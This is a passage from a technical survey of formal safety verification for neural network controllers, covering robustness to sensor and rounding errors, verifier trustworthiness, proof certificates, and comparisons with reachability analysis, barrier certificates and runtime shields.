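The safety theorem assumes that the network is an exact function of real numbers, that the sensors measure the true state, and that the car carries out each command exactly. In a real car, the processor rounds the result of almost every operation, the radar readings are slightly off, and the car brakes slightly more or less than commanded.

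Small errors can break the guarantee because some margins are tiny or zero. At a closing speed of 25, the cruise-control monitor accepts zero acceleration only if the gap is larger than 5.625. If the true gap is 5.6 but the radar measures 5.7, a network that passed the test may output 0, and 0.1 seconds later the car is too close to stop. Rounding can cause the same problem with much smaller errors. The output of the one-neuron network $\mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$ reaches its limit of $z^2/4$ at $z = 2$ but never exceeds it, so NCubeV reports that the network is safe. An implementation whose output is a billionth too high at $z = 2$ exceeds the limit.

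*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends VerSAILLE to errors in sensing, computing and acting. The method first checks whether the envelope can tolerate any errors, then whether the network does. Finally, it generates code for the network, keeping rounding error within the bound proved safe.

### A robot that can't back up

Their introductory example is a robot in a corridor, at distance $p$ from a wall. It works like the toy car, except that a positive velocity $v$ now means driving towards the wall. In the first version the robot can't reverse, and its envelope is

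$$v := \ast;\; ?(0 \le v \le V_{\max} \,\land\, Tv \le p).$$

In exact arithmetic this is safe, because the robot never covers more than the remaining distance before its next decision. Suppose the actual velocity can differ from the commanded one by up to $\delta$. Let $T = 1$, and let the robot start 1 metre from the wall and always command $v = 0$. If the error is always 0.01 metres per second towards the wall, the robot reaches the wall after 100 seconds and then hits it. If the error is one millionth of a metre per second, it reaches the wall after about eleven and a half days. Stopping earlier only postpones the crash, because the robot cannot regain lost distance. A guarantee for unlimited time therefore fails for every $\delta > 0$.

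Letting the robot reverse, with $-V_{\max} \le v \le V_{\max}$, fixes this. At the wall it must then command $-\delta$ or less, so that the worst error doesn't push it forwards. The command must also be at least $-V_{\max} + \delta$, so that an error in the other direction doesn't take the velocity below $-V_{\max}$. Both conditions can hold only if $\delta \le V_{\max}/2$, the bound that Teuber and colleagues prove. A second wall at distance $W$ adds the condition $\delta T \le W/2$, because the corridor must have room for the worst error in both directions.

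### Robustness as a game

The general definition uses differential game logic, which adds a second player to dL. One player, Angel, makes all choices by default. The notation $\alpha^d$ hands the choices in $\alpha$ to the other player, Demon, and $[\alpha]\,\varphi$ then means that Demon has a strategy that makes $\varphi$ true. Despite the names, Demon is the controller here and Angel is the adversary. An envelope is robust if this formula is valid:

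$$\varphi \rightarrow \big[\big(\mathit{err}_{in};\; \mathit{ctrl}^d;\; \mathit{err}_{out};\; \mathit{plant}\big)^\ast\big]\,\psi.$$

In each round, Angel distorts the measurements, Demon picks a command that the envelope allows, Angel distorts the command, and Angel decides how long the motion lasts. The original contract required every allowed command to be safe, whereas robustness requires only one command per state that stays safe under every error within the bounds.

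If both errors are zero, the definition requires only that the envelope always offer some action. This closes the loophole mentioned at the start, where an envelope is trivially safe in dL because its tests always fail. In the game, such an envelope leaves Demon with no legal move, so Demon loses.

A proof in game logic can be hard to find, so the first theorem gives a condition in plain real arithmetic. Let $s_0$ be the true state, $s_1$ the state as measured, $s_2$ the state after the command and $s_3$ the state after the error in the command. The formulas $\zeta_{in}$ and $\zeta_{out}$ describe the possible errors. The envelope is robust if

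$$\forall s_0\, \forall s_1\, \exists s_2\, \forall s_3\; \Big(\zeta_s(s_0) \land \zeta_{in}(s_0, s_1) \rightarrow \zeta_c(s_1, s_2) \land \big(\zeta_{out}(s_2, s_3) \rightarrow \zeta_c(s_0, s_3)\big)\Big)$$

is valid. For every true state inside the invariant and every measurement of it, there must be a command that the monitor accepts for the measured state. After any error, the monitor must still accept that command for the true state. The formula contains no loop and no differential equation, so an algorithm can decide it.

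The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It may fail at a state that satisfies the invariant but that the system never reaches, and the envelope could still be robust with a tighter invariant. If the invariant equals the starting condition, as in the cruise control, the system can start in any state that satisfies the invariant, so a failure can't be attributed to an unreachable state.

The second theorem is about a particular network. It replaces "there is a command" with the network's own command, described by $\kappa_g$. If

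$$\zeta_s(s_0) \land \zeta_{in}(s_0, s_1) \land \kappa_g(s_1, s_2) \land \zeta_{out}(s_2, s_3) \rightarrow \zeta_c(s_0, s_3)$$

holds for all four states, then the loop with the network is safe for unlimited time under all errors within the bounds. The earlier induction still works, because every round ends with a command that the envelope allows in the true state. (Teuber and colleagues give the proofs of both theorems in an extended version.)

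For a cruise control with an error in its output, the query becomes

$$\zeta_s(p, v) \;\land\; -\delta \le \varepsilon \le \delta \;\land\; \lnot\,\zeta_c(p, v, a^+ + \varepsilon).$$

The only addition is the variable $\varepsilon$, so a counterexample now consists of a state and an error. The query is still polynomial, so NCubeV can check it. Where the worst error is obvious, one can substitute it for $\varepsilon$. For the robot and one wall, the worst error is always $+\delta$.

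It helps to check the envelope first, because no network can pass the second test if the envelope isn't robust. A user who skips the first test might retrain networks indefinitely without finding out that the problem is in the model.

The robot's controller shows how a small change can create a margin. It is a formula instead of a network:

$$v = M - \frac{100}{p + 10}.$$

With $M = 10$ and $T = 1$, it passes the exact test but commands a velocity of exactly 0 at the wall, so any error can cause a crash. With $M = 9.5$, the robot settles about 0.53 from the wall and backs away if it gets closer. KeYmaera X proves this version safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the velocity, for one wall and for two walls 100 apart. The margin is very thin, because a robot at the wall that measures a distance of 0.25 commands about $-0.256$, and the worst velocity error reduces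 this to $-0.006$, which is barely away from the wall.

Angel may choose a new error in every round or repeat the same one forever, so the result covers both random noise and a sensor that always reads too high. It doesn't cover errors beyond the bound, and many common noise models, such as the normal distribution, have no strict bound. If one reading in a billion has an error beyond the bound and the controller takes ten readings per second, such an error occurs about once every three years of driving.

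### Finding an implementation within the error bound

The value of $\delta$ then limits how much rounding error is allowed. Teuber and colleagues use this allowance for fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as an integer with an implied binary point. With four bits after the point, the numbers are multiples of 1/16, and truncation turns 0.3 into 0.25. With $\pi$ bits after the point, truncating a number changes it by at most $2^{-\pi}$. Fixed-point operations need only integer arithmetic and shifts, which suits small chips.

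The tool Daisy chooses the number of bits. It starts with very few bits per variable and raises the number for all variables together until the worst-case error is within the budget. It then splits the variables into groups and tries removing bits from some of them. Of the versions that still meet the budget, it keeps the one with the smallest estimated circuit. To bound the error, Daisy tracks a range of possible values for every intermediate result, so the bound applies to all inputs in the given range, not only tested ones.

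For the robot, a uniform 32-bit version takes 68 clock cycles and has an error of at most 0.00000537, about 1/46,000 of the 0.25 that the proof allows. When allowed an error of up to 0.25, Daisy found a version that uses at most 17 bits and takes 30 cycles.

Daisy handles neither loops nor matrices, so Teuber and colleagues wrote a program that unrolls the network into a long list of single operations. They wrote a second program to restore the loops after tuning, because the unrolled code can overwhelm the compiler that turns it into a circuit. They also considered Aster, a tool made for networks, but it supports at most 32 bits and overestimates the ranges in deeper networks too much.

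### Cruise control and aircraft under error

The 2024 cruise-control envelope was not robust. On the edge of its invariant, the only allowed command is full braking at exactly 100, so any error, however small, leads to a violation, and retraining can't change this. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved the new version safe and robust in KeYmaera X.

Any such revision must reserve more distance. Suppose $\delta = 1$ and the braking must stay within the physical limit of 100 even after the error. The controller then has to aim for 99 and can rely on only 98. At a closing speed of 25, the car needs a distance of about 3.19 to stop closing in, compared with 3.125 before. This increase is small, and the highway envelope already reserves a larger extra distance because it assumes a guaranteed minimum braking force.

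With the new envelope, the 256-neuron network from the 2024 study passed for errors of up to 1. In the 2024 result, a backup brake had to take over in a small box just behind the front car. The 2025 paper doesn't say how it treats that box, where the monitor leaves the network the least room for error.

A second cruise control chooses between full braking, zero acceleration and full acceleration by comparing three scores. Errors affect this network differently, because a tiny one can flip the decision when two scores are nearly equal. If each score can be off by 0.01, any action whose score is within 0.02 of the highest might be chosen, so the network passes only if the monitor accepts all of these actions. The network passed for $\delta = 0.01$. This also shows that its envelope is robust to that degree, since a network that passes is itself a winning strategy for Demon.

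The same reasoning applies to the two aircraft networks that passed in 2024, which are used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Both passed again, with the original envelope by Jeannin and colleagues.

| Network | Error bound | Check without error | Check with error | Bits if uniform | Bits saved by tuning | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, continuous | 1.0 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 32 | 3.7% | 567 |
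| Cruise control, three actions | 0.01 | 59 s | 1 min | 32 | 2.1% | 579 |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | $25^{-3}$ | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 42 | 6.2% | 655 |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | $25^{-3}$ | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 42 | 5.2% | 656 |

Taken literally, $25^{-3}$ is 0.000064, but this is an odd way to write an error bound and may be a slip for $25 \cdot 10^{-3}$. Either way, the robustness is limited, and the earlier restrictions to level flight and two of the nine networks still apply.

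Teuber and colleagues conclude that accounting for errors adds no significant overhead to the check. This is fair for three of the networks, but checking the continuous cruise control took 4.6 times as long with errors included, probably because its more complex formula leads to more queries for nnenum.

Tuning saved much less here than for the robot. The continuous cruise control still needs 31 or 32 bits per variable, even though its output is allowed to be off by a whole unit, probably because worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer. If each of four layers could enlarge the error by a factor of 30 (an invented number), the total factor would be 810,000, which would use up about 20 bits. The real errors are probably far smaller, but Daisy has to guarantee the bound. The circuits are hardly smaller or faster than ordinary 32-bit or 42-bit ones, so the main benefit for these networks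 is the guarantee.

At an assumed clock rate of 100 MHz, 567 cycles take less than 6 millionths of a second, and a car closing at 25 metres per second moves about 0.14 millimetres in that time. The model leaves out this delay, which seems harmless.

Sensor noise has been tested less. In the continuous cruise control and the aircraft study, the error enters only after the network has computed its output. The robot is the only example worked out with a faulty measurement.

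Abouelwafa and Platzer (2026) address fragile edges in the logic itself, with a robust version of dL. Claims must be strictly true, as in $x > 0$, while assumptions count as only marginally true, as in $x \ge 0$. They argue that this loses little, because the difference has no practical relevance for a physical system. The robust logic would have caught the flaw on the edge of the printed cruise-control invariant, where the cars touch. They aim to reason about robust systems without tracking errors by hand. Daisy, however, needs a specific number, so the two approaches probably complement each other.

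### What a user still has to trust

If NCubeV returns "unsafe", anyone can check the result by running the network on the counterexample and evaluating the formula. A "safe" result has no such simple check, and it relies on a long chain of tools.

| Part | What it has to get right | Arithmetic | Independently checked in these studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KeYmaera X | the envelope is safe, the monitor is correct | symbolic | yes, its core checks every proof step |
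| Mathematica, called by KeYmaera X | facts about real numbers | exact | no |
| Reduction theorem | a passed query makes the loop safe | none | proof on paper |
| Translation into a query | the query means "invariant and not monitor" | none | partly |
| NCubeV | linear bounds hold, tiles cover everything | mixed | no |
| PicoSAT | no tile is missing | none | no |
| nnenum | no counterexample region is missing | floating point | no |
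| Z3 | discarded regions really are spurious | exact | no |
| Daisy and the circuit compiler | the rounding error stays below $\delta$ | interval bounds | no |

KeYmaera X is the most reliable tool in the chain. Every proof has to pass through its small core, so a bug in the automatic proof search can make a proof fail but can't create a false theorem. Researchers have also embedded proof checkers for the logic in the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle, which suggests that a fully verified core is feasible. The main weakness is that KeYmaera X sends real arithmetic problems to an outside program, Mathematica in these studies, and accepts the answers.

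The risk of error in the translation is easy to underestimate. ModelPlex derives the monitor with a proof, but the user still adds value ranges and encodes how the software turns outputs into commands. For the aircraft networks, Teuber and colleagues first compared the nine scores pairwise, which would have made the search go through all 362,880 possible orderings. They then used a condition that specifies only which score is highest. This simplification is sensible, but a mistake in it would change what NCubeV proves. The 2025 paper mistakenly puts the invariant on both sides of the arrow in the general form of its central condition, so a tool that implemented it literally would approve every network. The worked example on the next page correctly has the monitor on the right. In the highway study, KeYmaera X checked the simplified condition, which is the safer approach.

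nnenum is the largest part that computes in floating point. The theorem assumes a sound verifier, and a program that rounds meets this assumption only approximately. Its decisions depend on whether certain polytopes are empty, and if a polytope is extremely thin, a rounding error can make it look empty. nnenum would then drop a region that may contain a counterexample.

Z3's exact arithmetic can't repair this, because it never sees a region that nnenum has dropped. Even the regions it does see come with rounded numbers. Take the one-neuron network again, and suppose rounding changes its linear function from $z - 1$ to $z - 1 + e$. Z3 then has to decide whether

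$$(z - 2)^2 < 4e$$

has a solution. It has one if $e$ is $10^{-16}$ and none if $e$ is zero or negative. With no margin at all, the last digit decides the verdict. A network that passes with $\delta = 1$ probably has enough slack to make errors of this size irrelevant, but turning "probably" into a proof would require a bound on nnenum's own errors.

Somebody could also exploit rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the network's exact output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if it bounds the output that the deployed network produces, including the effects of rounding. They argue that none of the leading verifiers they know of is practically sound.

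The attack by Szász and colleagues exploits the fact that the order of floating-point operations matters. In standard double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. A network can contain neurons that detect such differences, making it behave well in one computing environment and badly in another. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to networks built this way.

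These networks are built by an attacker, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. But the risk might matter to a company that buys a network from a supplier. The fixed-point method offers some protection because Daisy bounds the error of the code that will run. The hidden neurons would make that bound enormous, so Daisy would not meet the error budget. The protection doesn't extend to rounding inside nnenum.

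### Proofs that another program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) judges that directly verifying a mature network verifier would be close to infeasible, because such tools are large and complex. The alternative to verifying nnenum itself is to have the verifier write a proof for each answer and a much simpler program check it, so that only the checker needs to be correct.

SAT solvers, the kind of program PicoSAT is, have done this for years. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a small example with four conditions on two yes-or-no variables:

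1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$
4. not $x$ or not $y$

No assignment satisfies all four conditions, and this can be proved in two steps. The first step derives $x$, citing conditions 1 and 2. If $x$ were false, condition 1 would make $y$ true and condition 2 would fail. The second step uses $x$ with conditions 3 and 4 to reach a contradiction. Because each step lists its reasons in order, the checker never has to search. This makes the checker simple enough that researchers could verify it formally. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking such a proof can now take less time than finding it.

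For networks, the most developed system is the proof-producing version of Marabou, the verifier used in *Vancomycert*. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes Marabou's proofs as trees. Each branching point splits the proof into cases, typically by whether a neuron is on or off, and each leaf holds a list of numbers that proves that leaf's case impossible.

The gentle toy network, $v = -0.5\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(p)$, needs only two leaves. Suppose the query is $p \ge 0.01$ and $p + v \le 0$.

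- If the neuron is off, then $p \le 0$. Together with $p \ge 0.01$, this gives $0.01 \le 0$.
- If the neuron is on, then $v = -0.5p$, so the query requires $0.5p \le 0$. Half of the condition $p \ge 0.01$ is $0.5p \ge 0.005$, and together they give $0.005 \le 0$.

The numbers in a leaf are multipliers for the conditions, here 1 and 1/2. A checker multiplies each condition by its multiplier, adds the results and looks for a contradiction. If it uses fractions instead of floating-point numbers, it makes no rounding errors, even if the verifier that found the proof made many.

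*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that Marabou has a built-in checker and that a separate one exists in Imandra, a programming language with a theorem prover. With an external checker, others can write their own version and choose between a fast one and an exact one.

Proof size is the main obstacle. The tree grows with the number of case splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can be exponential in the number of neurons. That paper uses simplified networks to produce proofs, and the work on proof minimization tries to shrink proofs afterwards. Proofs can also help the verifier. *PICID* (2025) uses them to learn which combinations of neuron cases lead to a contradiction, so the search can skip those combinations later.

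Mosaic's design leaves room for all this, because it can use any complete linear verifier that returns counterexamples. With Marabou in place of nnenum, the last call for each tile would come with a proof that no region is missing. PicoSAT's claim that no tile is missing could have a proof in the SAT format, with extra steps for the combinations that Z3 ruled out. For the spurious regions, one would need certificates about polynomials. Some are very short. The identity

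$$\frac{z^2}{4} - (z - 1) = \frac{(z-2)^2}{4}$$

proves at a glance that the one-neuron network never exceeds its limit. A general method for such certificates is harder, but they would involve only the network's few inputs.

Nobody seems to have built this chain yet, and the aircraft networks would be a demanding first case because a single network can require up to 19,000 linear queries. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* expects that certificates for systems that change over time will need new formal libraries about differential equations. VerSAILLE avoids this difficulty by dividing the proof. KeYmaera X has already proved everything about the motion, so the missing certificates concern only logic, linear arithmetic and polynomials.

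## How does the approach compare with other ways of making neural controllers safe?

VerSAILLE is one of several ways to guarantee that a neural network controller is safe. The methods differ mainly in how long the guarantee lasts and what someone must supply first.

| Method | Guarantee lasts | Somebody has to supply | When the check happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerSAILLE with NCubeV | unlimited time | a proved envelope | before use |
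| Closed-loop reachability | a fixed period | a model of the motion, a set of starting states | before use |
| Barrier certificate | unlimited time | a model of the motion, a certificate function | before use |
| Shield | unlimited time | a proved envelope, a fallback action | at every decision |
| Vehicle with a proof assistant | unlimited time | a hand-written proof, a linear condition on the network | before use |

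### Closed-loop reachability

Reachability tools track the whole set of possible states forward in time. Shen and Chou (2026) describe one common design in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*. At each decision, the tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states. It then computes where the system can move from those states before the next decision, using a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the polynomial's error.

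As a small example, let $x$ follow $x' = x$ from $x = 1$ for 0.1 seconds. The tool approximates the solution by $1 + t$ and guesses that the error lies between 0 and 0.01. It then puts the guess back into the equation and integrates:

$$1 + \int_0^t \big(1 + s + [0,\, 0.01]\big)\, ds \;=\; 1 + t + \tfrac12 t^2 + [0,\, 0.01]\,t.$$

The part beyond $1 + t$ is at most $0.005 + 0.001 = 0.006$. This lies inside the guess, which proves the guess correct. The true error is about 0.0052, so the next step starts from a set that is slightly too large, and the excess can build up over many steps.

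Teuber and colleagues ran four reachability tools on their four-layer cruise-control network, trying several settings for each tool. They tested only a tiny part of the states that NCubeV had covered.

| Tool | Settings tried | Share of states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 4 | 0.009% | 711 s | safe for 0.1 s |
| JuliaReach | 4 | 0.009% | – | no answer |
| CORA | 10 | 0.009% | – | no answer |
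| POLAR | 12 | 0.009% | – | no answer |
| NCubeV | 1 | 100% | 124 s | safe for unlimited time |

The cruise control decides at least every 0.1 seconds, so NNV's result covers a single round.

The comparison favours NCubeV in several ways. NCubeV's developers ran the comparison themselves, and somebody who knows CORA or POLAR well might have found settings that work. The other tools came from a 2022 competition, so the results are weak evidence about their current versions. The 124 seconds exclude the work of writing and proving the envelope, which the other tools don't need. That time is also for the retrained network, and it covers only the states outside the small box where a backup brake takes over. The paper describes the other runs as using the original network.

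So the run times can't be used to rank the tools. The difference between proving safety for 0.1 seconds and for unlimited time is harder to attribute to the choice of tool, because a better reachability tool would cover a longer but still finite period. Teuber and colleagues call the two problems categorically different.

### Why the curved invariant was out of reach

A reachability tool could give a guarantee without a time limit if it showed that every trajectory starting inside the invariant stays inside it for one round. By induction, every trajectory would then stay inside for all later rounds too. Teuber and colleagues tried this with NNV, but NNV accepts only straight-edged sets. The edge of the cruise control's invariant is a parabola, so they had to approximate that edge.

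A set drawn just outside the invariant includes states from which no network can stop in time, so they drew it just inside. Some states near the edge must be excluded in any case, because the slack $2Bp - v^2$ stays exactly constant under full braking. A car on the edge therefore stays there, and if the computed set is even slightly too large, it crosses the edge.

They split the state space into strips 0.25 wide along the gap dimension and discarded closing speeds within 5 of the edge. With these settings, NNV approved the retrained network for gaps between 2 and 3. It also approved the original network, although NCubeV had found concrete counterexamples for it.

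The check went wrong because it skipped the states where the network has the least freedom. At a gap of 2.5, the invariant allows closing speeds up to about 22.4, but the check stopped at about 17.4. Braking at a little over 36 is enough at that speed, while at a closing speed of 22 the monitor requires more than 95.

Curved sets would remove the need to approximate the parabola, but a tool that rounds outwards would still have no margin at the edge. VerSAILLE avoids the problem because KeYmaera X proves symbolically that full braking preserves the slack. An envelope with some margin at its edge, like the one revised to tolerate actuator errors, would probably suit reachability tools better.

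### Faster reachability in 2026

Reachability tools have become much faster since that comparison. In *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2026) lay a grid over the states and compute a lower and an upper value for the nonlinear motion at each grid point. Flat pieces connect neighbouring points to form a lower and an upper surface, and the true function lies between them. Both surfaces are piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, so a single optimisation problem with linear constraints and yes-or-no choices can describe the network and the motion together. The paper reports a roughly tenfold improvement over the previous state of the art.

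This encoding doesn't scale to large networks. *Closing the Loop* keeps the grid-based surfaces but replaces the optimisation problem with the method that α,β-CROWN uses on networks alone. Its tool, CLIPPER, unrolls the loop into one graph with a copy of the network and the motion for every time step. It then pushes linear bounds through the whole graph on a graphics processor.

Treating the loop as one graph preserves the connection between a state and the command it produces. Take the toy car with the gentle network, $v = -0.5p$, and let $p$ lie between 1 and 2. If a tool tracks only the separate ranges of $p$ and $v$, then $v$ lies between −1 and −0.5 and $p + v$ could be anything from 0 to 1.5, so the tool can't rule out that the car reaches the wall. If the tool also uses the relation between $v$ and $p$, it gets $p + v = 0.5p$, which lies between 0.5 and 1.

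When the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem by fixing a neuron as on or off, or by dividing the range of a state at any time step. Verifiers that check a network alone can also fix neurons or divide the range of the inputs, but they have no later states to divide. With the same number of pieces, splitting later states as well made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks.

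The evaluation uses the 12 benchmark instances from the 2025 reachability competition. OvertPoly is the tool built on polyhedral enclosures. OVERTVerify is an older tool built on OVERT, and NCubeV also uses OVERT's bounds. Times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Time steps | CLIPPER | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | immrax | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 10.0 | 60.4 |
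| Oscillator (TORA 1) | 20 | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 | no answer | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 30 | 865.1 | unsupported | unsupported | no answer | 265.1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | no answer | unsupported | unsupported | no answer | no answer |

CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 instances, CORA 8 and immrax 7. CLIPPER certified six of the eight instances whose required property holds. In the other four, the property is false, so "handled" means that CLIPPER computed the reachable sets. CORA is faster on the unicycle and on both navigation tasks, probably because CLIPPER describes each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes, which fits badly when the set rotates.

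The table also shows that the factor of ten does not hold for every system. OvertPoly is about nine times as fast as OVERTVerify on the cruise control and four times as fast on the unicycle, but it is less than twice as fast on the oscillator and slower on a simple pendulum.

CLIPPER's 0.5 seconds and NCubeV's 124 seconds aren't comparable. The competition's cruise control is a different model with six state variables, and CLIPPER checks it for only 50 steps from a limited set of starting states. The evaluation also replaces the continuous motion with Euler steps, so it can miss a collision between two time steps, like the earlier one in which the cars touched after 0.053 seconds and separated again by 0.1 seconds.

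Reachability analysis has several advantages over a control envelope. It doesn't require an invariant or a manual proof, so an engineer can apply it to a plant that nobody has studied in differential dynamic logic. It can show that a system reaches a goal, whereas VerSAILLE guarantees only safety. It can also prove a system safe even if the network would give dangerous commands in states the system never enters.

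The new tools are fast enough that Shen and Chou use reachable sets both while training a controller and while a robot plans its next moves, in experiments with up to 72 dimensions. A guarantee over a short period may be enough for a robot that replans constantly, but it isn't enough for a cruise control that has to stay safe for a whole trip.

### Learned barrier certificates

A barrier certificate removes the time limit without following the system forward. It is a function $h$ of the state that is negative in every bad state. For a plant $x' = f(x, u)$ with a network $N$ as its controller, Li and colleagues give the condition

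$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x, N(x)) \;\ge\; -\alpha\, h(x) \qquad \text{whenever } h(x) \ge 0,$$

with some constant $\alpha > 0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes as the system moves. The function may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. After time $t$ it is still at least $h(x_0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, where $x_0$ is the starting state, so a system that starts with a positive value keeps one forever.

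For the toy car, we can take $h = p$, whose rate of change is $v$. The gentle network satisfies the condition with $\alpha = 0.5$, because $-0.5p \ge -0.5p$. The steep network, $v = -2p$, satisfies it with $\alpha = 2$, although it drove the car into the wall when commands were a second apart. The condition assumes that the controller updates its command continuously, in which case the steep network's car would slow down as it approached the wall and never reach it. Other versions of the method work in discrete steps, but Teuber and colleagues point out that these only approximate continuous motion. An envelope includes the delay $T$ from the start.

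The cruise control's slack, $m = 2Bp - v^2$, can serve as a barrier function too. Its rate of change is $2v(B - a)$, so the condition becomes

$$2v(B - a) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,(2Bp - v^2).$$

At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, with $B = 100$, this requires $a \ge 100 - 7.5\alpha$. The car must brake at 92.5 or more when $\alpha = 1$, and at 25 or more when $\alpha = 10$. When $\alpha = 12$, the condition allows braking at 10, but the monitor rejects anything below about 21.6 because the car may have to keep the command for 0.1 seconds.

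Both methods therefore reduce unlimited time to a condition on single states, and in this example they even use the same function. VerSAILLE takes the invariant from a proof that a person wrote or found in the literature, whereas barrier methods can search for $h$ automatically, often by training a second neural network. A verifier tests each candidate, and its counterexamples go into the next round of training. Barrier methods are the better option when nobody knows an invariant.

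But verification is then harder, because the condition multiplies the gradient of one network by an expression that contains another, which makes it nonlinear even for a simple plant. The certificate is also specific to one controller, so the old $h$ may no longer work after retraining. A failed check doesn't show whether the problem is in the controller or the certificate.

A control barrier function does not depend on one controller. It requires only that each state have some available command that satisfies the inequality. If the command enters the motion linearly and has a limited range, checking the extreme commands is enough. For the cruise control, full braking keeps the slack constant, so the slack is a control barrier function for every positive $\alpha$. Like an envelope, such a function separates acceptable commands from unacceptable ones before anyone trains a network.

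As of 2024, researchers had verified learned certificates only at a small scale. According to Teuber and colleagues, related work with unlimited-time guarantees had not gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings. For continuous time, the verified controllers were single-layer linear functions, and the proofs used dReal, a solver that timed out on the cruise control.

These figures are probably out of date. Li and colleagues show how to pass the barrier condition to α,β-CROWN, which can bound gradients as well as outputs and runs on graphics processors. Teuber and colleagues suggest that NCubeV could also check such conditions, which are also nonlinear queries about networks, but leave this to future work.

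### Monitors and shields

A shield evaluates the monitor formula while the car drives and replaces any command that violates it. Mitsch describes this replacement in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* as a switch to a correct fallback strategy.

A shield's guarantee also has no time limit, because VerSAILLE's induction requires every executed command to pass the monitor. NCubeV proves this in advance for all states, while a shield enforces it one decision at a time. A shield works regardless of the network's size and internal structure, so it could screen a camera-based network far too large for NCubeV, as long as other sensors supply the gap and the relative velocity.

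For a single cruise control, evaluating the monitor ten times a second takes less computation than searching through every possible input. But the monitor has to keep running as long as the car is in use, and its software and measurements have to be right every time. A verified network doesn't need a monitor, at least within the states and ranges that the query covered.

A shield also needs a fallback that is always available. The cruise control has one because its envelope always permits full braking. The aircraft envelope permits the system to keep its current advisory as long as the invariant holds, so a shield could reject a bad reversal and keep the old advisory. That would address many of the counterexamples NCubeV found in the aircraft networks. But the envelope also rejects many of the mild early advisories that the ACAS X engineers chose deliberately, so the shield would override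 those too.

Shields confine learning to options that engineers have already verified, as Mitsch notes, but a network that passes NCubeV's check has to stay within the same limits. The practical difference is that a network trained to respect the envelope can start braking early and gently, while one that relies on a shield may keep approaching until the shield brakes at full force.

The amount of reward lost also depends on which action replaces the controller's choice. In the highway simulations with ordinary traffic, Justified Speculative Control lost less reward than VeriPhy, whose only fallback is to brake.

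To make interventions rarer, Mitsch proposes using the monitor during training as well. The monitor's formula can return a safety margin instead of true or false, and this margin becomes part of the reward. For the cruise control, a natural margin is the difference between the two sides of the end-of-interval comparison. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, it is −125 for zero acceleration, −9 for braking at 20 and +150 for braking at 50. The network therefore learns, without having to crash, that braking at 20 is nearly enough.

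Run-time monitoring can also detect that the world differs from the model, which no check before deployment can do. The cruise-control proof assumes that the front car never brakes. If it does, the gap shrinks faster than the model allows, and a monitor that compares the measured motion with the model can raise an alarm. The alarm may come too late to prevent a collision, but without it the car would keep driving even though the proof no longer applied. Mitsch also suggests comparing safety margins in the simulator with those on the road, which could show that conditions have changed before anything goes wrong, but he lists this as an open challenge.

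Verification and shielding also work well together. For example, the retrained cruise control needs its backup brake only in one small box of states.

### Dividing the proof with Vehicle and Rocq

Theorem provers other than KeYmaera X can also handle the system's side of the proof. Vehicle is a language for stating properties of neural networks. From one specification, it generates queries for the network verifier Marabou and a matching statement for a proof assistant such as Rocq or Agda. Vehicle itself can only establish that a network satisfies a linear condition on its inputs and outputs. It doesn't prove anything about motion over time.

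*Vancomycert* uses Vehicle for the antibiotic controller mentioned earlier. A dose $D$ given at time 0 adds

$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

to the concentration in the blood, where $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how fast the body absorbs and eliminates the drug and $V$ is a volume. The formula is full of exponentials, but the dose appears only as a factor. The contribution peaks at $t = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$, whatever the dose, and the height of the peak is a constant $\kappa$ times $D$. The condition on the network is therefore

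$$c + \kappa\, N(c, \dots) \le C_{\text{safe}},$$

where $c$ is the current concentration and the dots stand for temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight.

With invented constants of $k_a = 1$ and $k_e = 0.1$ per hour and $V = 50$ litres, a 1,000 mg dose adds at most 15.5 mg per litre, at a peak about 2.6 hours later. If the limit is 30 mg per litre and the current concentration is 18, the network may give a dose of up to about 775 mg.

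The Rocq proof is an induction over doses. It assumes that each new dose comes only after the previous one has peaked, so the contributions of all earlier doses are already falling. From then on, the total can't exceed the concentration when the new dose is given plus that dose's own peak. The proof covers any number of doses and all patients whose constants meet the assumptions. Marabou, however, needs specific numbers, so it must be run again for each new set of constants.

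As printed, the total includes only the doses and omits any drug in the blood before treatment. This looks easy to repair, because the same argument covers the leftover drug if it is already declining.

The restriction to linear arithmetic had several consequences:

- The exponentials in $\kappa$ are generally irrational, and Vehicle can't express them. The specification uses upper and lower bounds instead, which Rocq has to check.
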